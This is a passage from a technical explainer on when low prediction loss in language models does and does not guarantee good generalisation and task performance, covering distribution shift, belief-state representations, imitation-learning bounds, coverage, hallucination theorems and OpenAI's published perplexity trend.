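$$\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x)=\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,d(x)\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon,\qquad C=\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}$$

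The excess loss on a new distribution is at most the excess loss on the old one times the largest ratio of new to old probability. When the hypothetical town's forecasters moved to a region where type B days make up 90% of the total instead of 1%, that ratio was 90. The forecaster that said 0.5 on type B days had an excess loss of 0.0037 nats in the town, so its excess in the new region is at most 0.33 nats. Its actual excess equals this bound because all its errors fall on type B days, which became more common. For the forecaster that said 0.99 on type A days, the bound is 69 nats and the actual excess is 0.08 nats.

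The bound becomes useless well before the ratio is infinite. Always giving even odds on a two-way question keeps the excess loss at or below 0.693 nats, so a bound above that guarantees nothing better than a blind guess. For an excess loss of 0.0037 nats, this happens once some input becomes about 190 times as common as before. Ratios for texts grow with length. If every token in a certain kind of passage is 10% more likely in use than in training, a 100-token passage is nearly 14,000 times as likely. If even one of the new inputs never occurred in the old distribution, the ratio is infinite. And if the outcomes themselves change, for example because type A days become drier, the bound doesn't apply at all. The amount of reward lost to any of these errors also depends on the task.

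### Same held-out score, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much this freedom matters in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score about equally on held-out data, and they showed that such predictors often behave very differently in deployment. Their simplest example is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infection counts determine only the difference between the transmission and recovery rates. Many pairs of rates therefore fit the early data equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

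The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. Using a larger network and far more pretraining data reduced the problem but did not remove it. This network reached 86.2% on ordinary images with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but its standard deviation on images with altered contrast was still 1.9 points.

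Their language experiments used BERT, an early transformer. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 models correlated closely with human judgements, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models differed in how far they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

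Networks can fail in deployment for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with the flaw in an earlier skin-lesion classifier, which relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss had to use them, and all good copies would share the flaw. In the ResNet experiment, the copies failed to different degrees because the training images did not determine how to treat pixelated ones.

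Later work extended the question from networks' behaviour to their internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studied a class of models that includes GPT-style language models. Under a further assumption, two models in this class with identical output probabilities must have the same internal representations up to an invertible linear map. But the paper constructs pairs of models with nearly identical outputs and highly dissimilar representations. A proof about the internals of an exactly optimal network therefore may not hold for a nearly optimal one.

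### What the optimum requires inside the network

Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer joins at an unknown point. After either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the first history becomes 011, after which 0 is certain, and the second becomes 101, after which 0 and 1 are again equally likely. An observer who treated 01 and 10 as the same because they predict the same next token would have a higher expected loss one step later. To keep the loss at its minimum throughout, a predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, even if they give the same probabilities for the next token.

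This source is a small hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything seen so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting token $x$, then the belief after seeing $x$ is

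$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only its current internal state, so it cannot recover information it has discarded. A theorem from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, therefore implies that if a recurrent network has the lowest possible loss, its internal state contains all the information about the past that helps predict the future. Transformers can look back at every earlier token, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that they therefore have no inherent need to compress the past into one summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state broadly, as any function of the history that predicts the future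 as well as the full history does, so the full history itself qualifies. To encourage compression, both papers add a second training task in which the network predicts its own next internal state. Experiments are needed to determine whether an ordinary transformer forms compact belief states.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers represent ideal beliefs about hidden states in their activations. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the ideal belief after every history. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations where the same fractal appeared, with each history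 close to its correct place. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell. When they shuffled which belief went with which history, the pattern disappeared.

Beliefs and next-token probabilities carry the same information in Mess3, so Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on whether they differ. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had retained distinctions that matter only for later predictions, as the theory requires. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did. The theory does not require the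 beliefs to be linearly readable, and the paper cites a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this process perfectly without a linear representation, so the linearity reflects what gradient descent tends to produce.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from earlier tokens, could build these beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues ran five processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained network used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes an observer's beliefs about the processes depend on one another, so separate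 beliefs are no longer accurate. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later, if the loss in accuracy was large enough. A network can therefore have a structure during training that it would not have at the lowest expected loss. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to processes that influence one another.

Large language models also show signs of such beliefs, even for sources they were not trained on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Late in the sequences, linear regression recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations to those of a different belief, the predictions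 moved towards what that belief implied, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than that from the 2024 experiments, which did not test whether the network used its beliefs.

The models were still some way from the optimum. In most cases, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. The high $R^2$ values also call for caution, because the researchers chose processes that the models predict well, and because even sequences with only short-range patterns gave surprisingly high values in three of the four families.

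### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a good predictor does when it has to learn a related task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. Each of the 10 million sequences gave the successive positions of a star and up to ten planets. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

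The team then fine-tuned this network to predict gravitational force. After training on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find the law that its predictions followed. Five samples of systems yielded five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For comparison, they used the true masses, positions and velocities in a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

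Part of this failure follows from the training objective. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass of a small planet has almost no effect on its orbit. Two systems that differ only in that mass have nearly the same future, so a network can predict positions almost perfectly without distinguishing them. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the first test so that the masses cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals both masses, and again obtained a wrong law.

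Experiments with the board game Othello come closer to contradicting the belief-state results. Two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves later, so a predictor with the lowest loss must distinguish them. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with labels that depended only on the board, networks tended to give the same answer for boards with the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 means a network fully distinguishes different boards, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. Yet before fine-tuning, its preferred move had been legal 99.9% of the time. Pretraining also raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when it learned to judge which colour had more pieces, so the network must have retained a good deal of information about the board.

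The two sets of results are compatible. Shai and colleagues measured what information a network's activations contain, while Vafa and colleagues measured how a network generalises after further training on a few examples. The lowest population loss determines a network's outputs, and therefore what information must be available to it, but not its parameters. *Position* notes that networks that compute the same function with different parameters can respond differently to fine-tuning, so even an orbit predictor with zero excess loss could fail the force test. The orbit experiment does show that we can't infer from accurate prediction alone that a network will apply the underlying law elsewhere. Whether competence at many tasks would force a network to model its environment is a separate question.

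Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by an unrelated random vector at the start of training, so the network had to learn which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training and varied how many past positions the network could see.

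When the network was given 100 past positions, linear regression recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse from it almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force only approximately (about 0.9). When it was given just two, the force was recovered almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse only approximately (about 0.9). Either description is enough to predict the orbit because the star's pull was known in this experiment. Given that pull, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its velocity. A network needs this information to reach minimal loss, but it doesn't have to represent it in either particular form. The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. To obtain the representation closer to Newton's law, Liu and colleagues had to shorten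 the context and accept a higher prediction error.

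## How much task performance does a low prediction loss guarantee?

For a single decision, a low excess loss does guarantee good performance. Suppose that outcome $y$ has true probability $p(y)$ and a forecaster gives it probability $q(y)$. A listener then picks $a_q$, the action that would have the highest expected reward if the forecast were right. Let $a^*$ be the action that is really best, and let every reward $r(a,y)$ lie between 0 and 1. Under the forecast, $a_q$ looks at least as good as $a^*$, so any regret must come from the difference between $p$ and $q$:

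$$\mathbb E_p\big[r(a^*,y)-r(a_q,y)\big]\;\le\;\sum_y (p-q)\big(r(a^*,y)-r(a_q,y)\big)\;\le\;\sum_y|p-q|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sum_y p\ln\frac{p}{q}}$$

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of the square root of their Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average of the square roots of several numbers is never more than the square root of the numbers' average, so a forecaster with an excess loss of ε lowers its listener's task performance by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ on average. If ε is 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2.

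In some decisions, the regret comes very close to this limit. Suppose a bet pays 1 for naming the right outcome of two. The first outcome has a true probability of 0.6, but the forecast gives it just under 0.5. A listener who follows the forecast backs the second outcome and wins 40% of the time instead of 60%. The regret is 0.2, while the forecast's excess loss is 0.0201 nats. Because the limit scales with the square root of the excess loss, cutting the limit from 0.2 to 0.02 takes a hundredfold reduction in excess loss.

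More often, the bound is far above the actual regret. In the hypothetical town, the forecaster who said 0.5 on type B days had an excess loss of 0.0037 nats, which allows an average regret of up to 0.086, but the actual average was 0.003.

### Stand-in losses

With classifiers, too, the loss differs from what people care about. Developers usually want few errors, but a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes the number of errors, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. They therefore minimise a smooth stand-in such as log loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this is safe for two classes. If $y$ is +1 or −1 and the classifier outputs a score $s$, the stand-in loss is some function $\phi(ys)$. Minimising it also minimises the error rate if, on every input where one class is more likely, the score with the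 lowest expected stand-in loss has the sign of that class. A convex φ meets this condition exactly when it has a slope at zero and the slope is negative, as log loss does. For log loss, an excess error rate of θ requires an excess loss of at least

$$\tfrac12\big[(1+\theta)\ln(1+\theta)+(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]$$

At θ = 0.2 this is 0.0201 nats, the excess loss in the bet.

These results compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions. Within a restricted class, the function with the lowest log loss can make many more errors than others in the class. Suppose a classifier can only multiply one measurement $x$ by a weight $w$, and gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. In 80% of examples, $x=1$ and the class is positive; in the other 20%, $x=10$ and the class is negative. Any positive $w$ gets 80% of examples right. But increasing $w$ sharply raises the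 log loss on the examples with $x=10$, so the expected loss is lowest at $w\approx-0.13$, where the classifier gets 80% of examples wrong. More data would not help. The one-decision bound still holds, but it is no use here because the approximation error alone is 0.66 nats, and at that level the bound allows any regret.

### From one decision to 500 tokens

A language model's excess losses at successive positions add up. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total excess of 10 nats, and the one-decision bound becomes $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. Since no reward exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing at this excess loss for answers of 25 tokens or more.

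People also use language models differently from weather forecasts. They usually sample a text and use it, rather than working out the best action from the probabilities. The expected reward is then at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ below the source's, where $K$ is the total divergence. This bound reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, at 2 nats, or 100 tokens. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound that stays below 1, but at 10 nats it still allows a shortfall of 0.99998.

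Two hypothetical models show how much task performance can differ at nearly the same prediction loss. Suppose the source answers every prompt with a single correct solution of 500 tokens, and one wrong token ruins it. The steady model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98. The patchy model gives each correct token a probability of 1 on 99.9% of prompts, but $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, on the rest.

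| | Steady model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per token (nats) | 0.0202 | 0.0200 |
| Excess loss per answer (nats) | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Correct answers in one attempt | 0.004% | 99.9% |

These models have almost the same prediction loss, yet one almost always succeeds at the task and the other almost always fails. So at 10 nats per answer, even a better proof would not give a useful bound on task performance.

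### Imitating an expert

Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert, has studied how errors grow with the length of the sequence. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's next action. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy trains on situations that the expert reached, but in use its own mistakes can lead to different ones. If a car drifts towards the verge, for example, the training data may not show how to steer back.

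Suppose that the policy departs from the expert with probability $e$ at each of $H$ steps, that each step is worth at most 1, and that one mistake can forfeit everything afterwards. A first mistake at step $h$ costs at most $H-h+1$, so the expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} e\,(H-h+1)=\frac{e\,H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task, but 500 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in environments with only three states (recounted in Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The usual remedy was to let the expert correct the policy while it acts, which is often expensive or impossible.

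Foster and colleagues proved that log loss can remove the problem. The older analysis counted wrong actions step by step. Theirs uses the fact that minimising summed log loss is the same as fitting a probability distribution to whole trajectories, and it compares the learned distribution with the expert's as a single object. For a finite class Π of policies, $n$ recorded trajectories and a deterministic expert, the regret is at most of order

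$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can earn a point, then $R=H$ and the regret grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the regret, measured as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task, and in the game it fell slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

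The theorem requires that the class contain the expert's policy and that the same parameters be used at every step. If each step has a separate policy, the extra factor of $H$ returns. For stochastic experts, quadratic growth in $H$ is sometimes unavoidable.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the corresponding guarantee for text. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Hellinger distance $D$, where $D^2$ is the sum of $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ over all sequences and cannot exceed 2. If the class contains the source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model with the lowest training loss satisfies

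$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and for any reward between 0 and 1, its expected reward is at most $D$ below the source's. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.06, whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand.

This guarantee does not help with the 10-nat model, because it depends on having enough data for the size of the class and does not use the measured loss. It is also hard to use for a large network. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. Fifteen trillion tokens of text make 30 billion sequences of 500 tokens, which gives a bound on $D^2$ of 5.9. Since $D^2$ is never more than 2, the theorem in this form guarantees nothing about a model of that size. Counting parameter settings is a crude way to measure a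 class, and a finer measure might do better.

If no model in the class fits the source, the guarantee weakens further. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best model in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, but next-token prediction with log loss returns a model with a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2H$. The steady and patchy models suggest how this can happen. Suppose they are the only two in the class, and the patchy model gives correct tokens on its bad prompts a probability of $e^{-21}$ instead of $e^{-20}$. Its excess loss rises to 10.5 nats, so its rare but extreme failures outweigh its success on all other prompts, and training would now select the steady model, which almost never solves anything.

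Changing the loss helps only partly. Using smoothed probabilities and a new validation procedure, Rohatgi and colleagues limited the growth of the squared distance to roughly a factor of $H$, but they also proved that no method that adds up losses token by token can do fundamentally better. A known statistical estimator avoids the growth entirely, but it is impractical to compute. For a simple class of linear sequence models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to matching this estimator.

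### When a model can try many times

A model that rarely succeeds on its first attempt can still be useful if someone can check its answers. In best-of-N sampling, users draw $N$ responses and keep the one that scores highest, for example on a set of software tests. What matters then is whether good responses have enough probability to turn up at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by the coverage profile

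$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here π is the source, $\hat\pi$ is the model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a whole response. The profile is the share of the source's responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the source, so a low value is good despite the profile's name.

The coverage profile gives both an upper and a lower bound on how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of the source. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most a half, $2M\ln(1/\eta)$ samples are enough to bring the expected reward within $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\eta$ of the source's. For $M=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, that means about 9,200 samples. The lower bound comes from a task that rewards only the responses that the model makes at least $2N$ times too rare. In $N$ attempts, the model finds one of them at most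 half as often as the source produces one in a single attempt, so it falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Good coverage of the source is useful only if the source contains good answers. If only a tenth of its responses are correct, the shortfall on the task can be ten times as large.

A short calculation connects coverage to prediction loss. Let $t$ be the ratio $\pi/\hat\pi$. The divergence equals the average of $t\ln t-t+1$ over the model's own responses, and this expression is never negative. Wherever $t\ge N$, it is at least $t(\ln N-1)$, and the average of $t$ over that region is exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Therefore, for $N$ above $e$,

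$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln N-1}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

With a divergence of 10 nats, guaranteeing a value of 0.1 requires $\ln(N/e)=100$, so $N$ must be $e^{101}$, or about $10^{44}$ samples. Doubling the length of the answer at the same loss per token raises this to about $10^{87}$.

Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact in the worst case. A model that makes a tenth of the source's responses $e^{101}$ times too rare, and is otherwise accurate, has a divergence of 10.0 nats and needs that many samples. The two imaginary models need far fewer. The steady model makes every correct answer about 24,000 times too rare, so a hundred thousand attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. The patchy model's profile is 0.001 for every practical $N$, and more attempts on its bad prompts would not help. All three models have a divergence of about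 10 nats. The divergence is only the average of $\ln t$ over the source's responses, while the coverage profile describes how $\ln t$ is distributed.

### Why coverage can be good when the loss is bad

Chen and colleagues' central result is that training to predict tends to produce good coverage sooner than low population loss. An example is the town's forecaster whose ten recorded type B days were all wet. Its expected loss is infinite, but it fails to cover only dry type B days, which are one day in a thousand, so its coverage profile is about 0.001 for large $N$. In general, an event missing from $n$ examples is probably no more common than a small multiple of $1/n$. Giving it zero probability can make the loss infinite but can only slightly worsen the coverage.

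Their proof extends this reasoning to whole classes of models. Suppose a model assigns 1% of the source's responses probabilities that are at least $N$ times too low. About 1% of the training examples will then be such responses, and on each one the model's log loss will be at least $\ln N$ higher than the true distribution's. The model has limited scope to offset this extra loss on other examples, so with enough data it cannot have the lowest training loss. The resulting bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on sequence length, and part of it shrinks as $N$ grows. The divergence, by contrast, can be at least $H/4n$ even for a model with a single parameter.

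An experiment on finding paths through graphs agreed with this. As the paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the divergence rose in proportion to their length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

Like the horizon-free result, the theorem assumes that the class contains the source, and it applies to the model with exactly the lowest training loss. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent does not reach that model, and Chen and colleagues constructed a linear example in which the coverage of the model it produces again worsens with length. Rescaling the gradients to a similar size removed this dependence on length in their linear models. They acknowledge that any similar benefit from common optimisers such as Adam in deep networks is speculative.

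In a second graph experiment by Chen and colleagues, lower loss conflicted with better coverage. They gave small transformers graphs with four valid paths each, but the demonstrations always followed just one of the four. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. A feature of the whole graph indicated which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the networks to learn.

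The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. For large $N$, the later networks were less likely to find the demonstrated path within $N$ attempts. A simplified calculation shows why coverage can get worse as the divergence falls. A model that cannot tell which rule applies has a divergence of 0.693 nats if it follows each rule half the time, and 0.325 nats if it follows the common rule 90% of the time. The second model is right more often in one attempt (82% against 50%), but in eight attempts it succeeds on only 95.7% of graphs, compared with 99.6% for the first, because it rarely tries the less common rule.

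So the best checkpoint, or saved version of a network, depends on how many attempts it will have. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other and counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way did better under repeated sampling than those chosen for the lowest divergence.

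### Perfect on the task, infinitely bad at prediction

A policy can be optimal for a task and have the worst possible prediction loss. For some graphs in the networks' earlier training, each demonstration followed one of the four valid paths at random. If the task is only to get from start to finish, a policy that always gives the same valid path never fails. But three times out of four, the demonstration takes a path to which this policy gives zero probability, so its log loss is infinite. The reward depends only on whether the path is valid, whereas log loss also depends on how often the demonstrations use each path.

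Conversely, a good predictor can do badly at a task. If the source of its training data makes mistakes, a perfect imitation includes them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a good predictor can generate falsehoods even if every statement in its training data is true.

They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict from other facts. Each training document contains at most one such fact. The model generates text without a prompt. Two further assumptions do most of the work:

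- There are many more false statements of this kind than true ones.
- After the training data are known, every statement that did not appear in them is equally likely to be true.

The model must also be calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source. Calibration is measured on statements rather than single tokens because old models that looked only at the previous two words were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish.

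The argument starts from the facts that the training data missed. A classical estimate, due to Good and Turing, is that the chance of a fresh fact being new is about equal to the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly that much probability in total. But it can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99%, and for $n$ training documents,

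$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

This version gives no useful bound for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the third term 0.82. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) improved the bound and extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If a fifth of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, their theorem implies an error rate of at least 18%, minus any miscalibration. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is about equal to the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be much higher.

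Their proof treats generating valid statements as at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors, and test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating must be at least twice the classifier's error rate. Errors can therefore come from a class of models that is too small, as well as from arbitrary facts. For example, a model that sees only the last two words makes the same prediction after "completely out of" whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". If the two openings are equally common, it must get at least half of the endings ("her mind" or "his mind") wrong.

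Kalai and colleagues also explain why training on log loss tends to produce the calibration that the theorem requires. If the model assigns too much or too little total probability to the statements its judge would accept, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor and renormalising would lower the expected loss. A model at a minimum cannot be improved this way, provided its class is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

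If the source contains only true statements, a model with zero excess loss generates only true statements, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so the result above does not prove that the population optimum must hallucinate. But matching the source exactly would take a prohibitively large training set. If a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen, its best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, for an expected loss of 5.9 nats. If it then samples an answer, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Answering "I don't know" is never false, but a model that always gives this answer has an infinite loss if the source sometimes states the date.

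### How general is the hallucination theorem?

The theorem does not cover everything people call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or on systematic facts such as the sum of two numbers. Most published articles appear in many places, so invented references need another explanation, perhaps limited model capacity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version, makes the same distinction between one-off details and recurring patterns such as grammar.

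The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI also points out that models can abstain when uncertain. Later training can move a model away from the lowest prediction loss, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it.

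However, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under the two main assumptions of the original theorem, a model that innovates hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Collecting more data does not remove the problem if the model still innovates.

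Much of this result's strength comes from its assumptions. As Das and Srivastava note, "fact" in this framework means only a statement that the source could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that is not in Wikipedia. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out learning from patterns, which is how a model can correctly answer a sum it hasn't seen. That assumption seems reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch or an obscure person's birthday, but not for most of what people ask language models, where the theorem gives no lower bound.

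Whether a guess is a failure also depends on how the task is scored. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365 and saying "I don't know" scores zero, so the task optimum is to guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and guessing a random date has an expected score of −8.97.

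## Has lower prediction loss gone with better task performance in practice?

The companies that build the strongest language models have rarely published how well those models predict unseen text. OpenAI did so in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. (A base model is a network that has finished pretraining and had no further training.)

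Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same skill. If a predictor gives the next token a probability of $q$, a program can store that token in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a better predictor makes smaller files. Pachocki believes that most methods for building AI systems mainly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a stronger claim, that progress on compression is the main way in which surprising new abilities emerge. The quoted passage also predicts more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without claiming to identify them. That level is about one bit per token, compared with about 1.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

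Pachocki also acknowledged four difficulties, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss doesn't correspond to any particular test of ability, it misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. That minimum is the irreducible loss, and without it we can't work out the excess loss. A fall from 0.75 to 0.70 nats would halve the excess if the irreducible loss were 0.65, but would cut it by only a ninth if the irreducible loss were 0.30. We can therefore use OpenAI's curve to rank its models by how well they predict the test text, but not to work out how close any of them is to the best possible predictor.

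Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In its two-line fit to the 13 published models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.70 would take more than nine years at the first rate and about 16 months at the second.

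The steep part of the curve may partly reflect a backlog of research, in which case the later rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model from about March 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

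Mowshowitz points out that the curve is flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with loss barely changing over almost three years. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) and from the move to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

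Capabilities rose quickly in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss began its steep fall almost two years later. The comparison is imperfect because the index covers all developers and the loss curve covers only OpenAI. Still, such fast progress before the steep fall suggests that lower loss was not the main source of new ability in those years.

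### Equal loss, unequal scores

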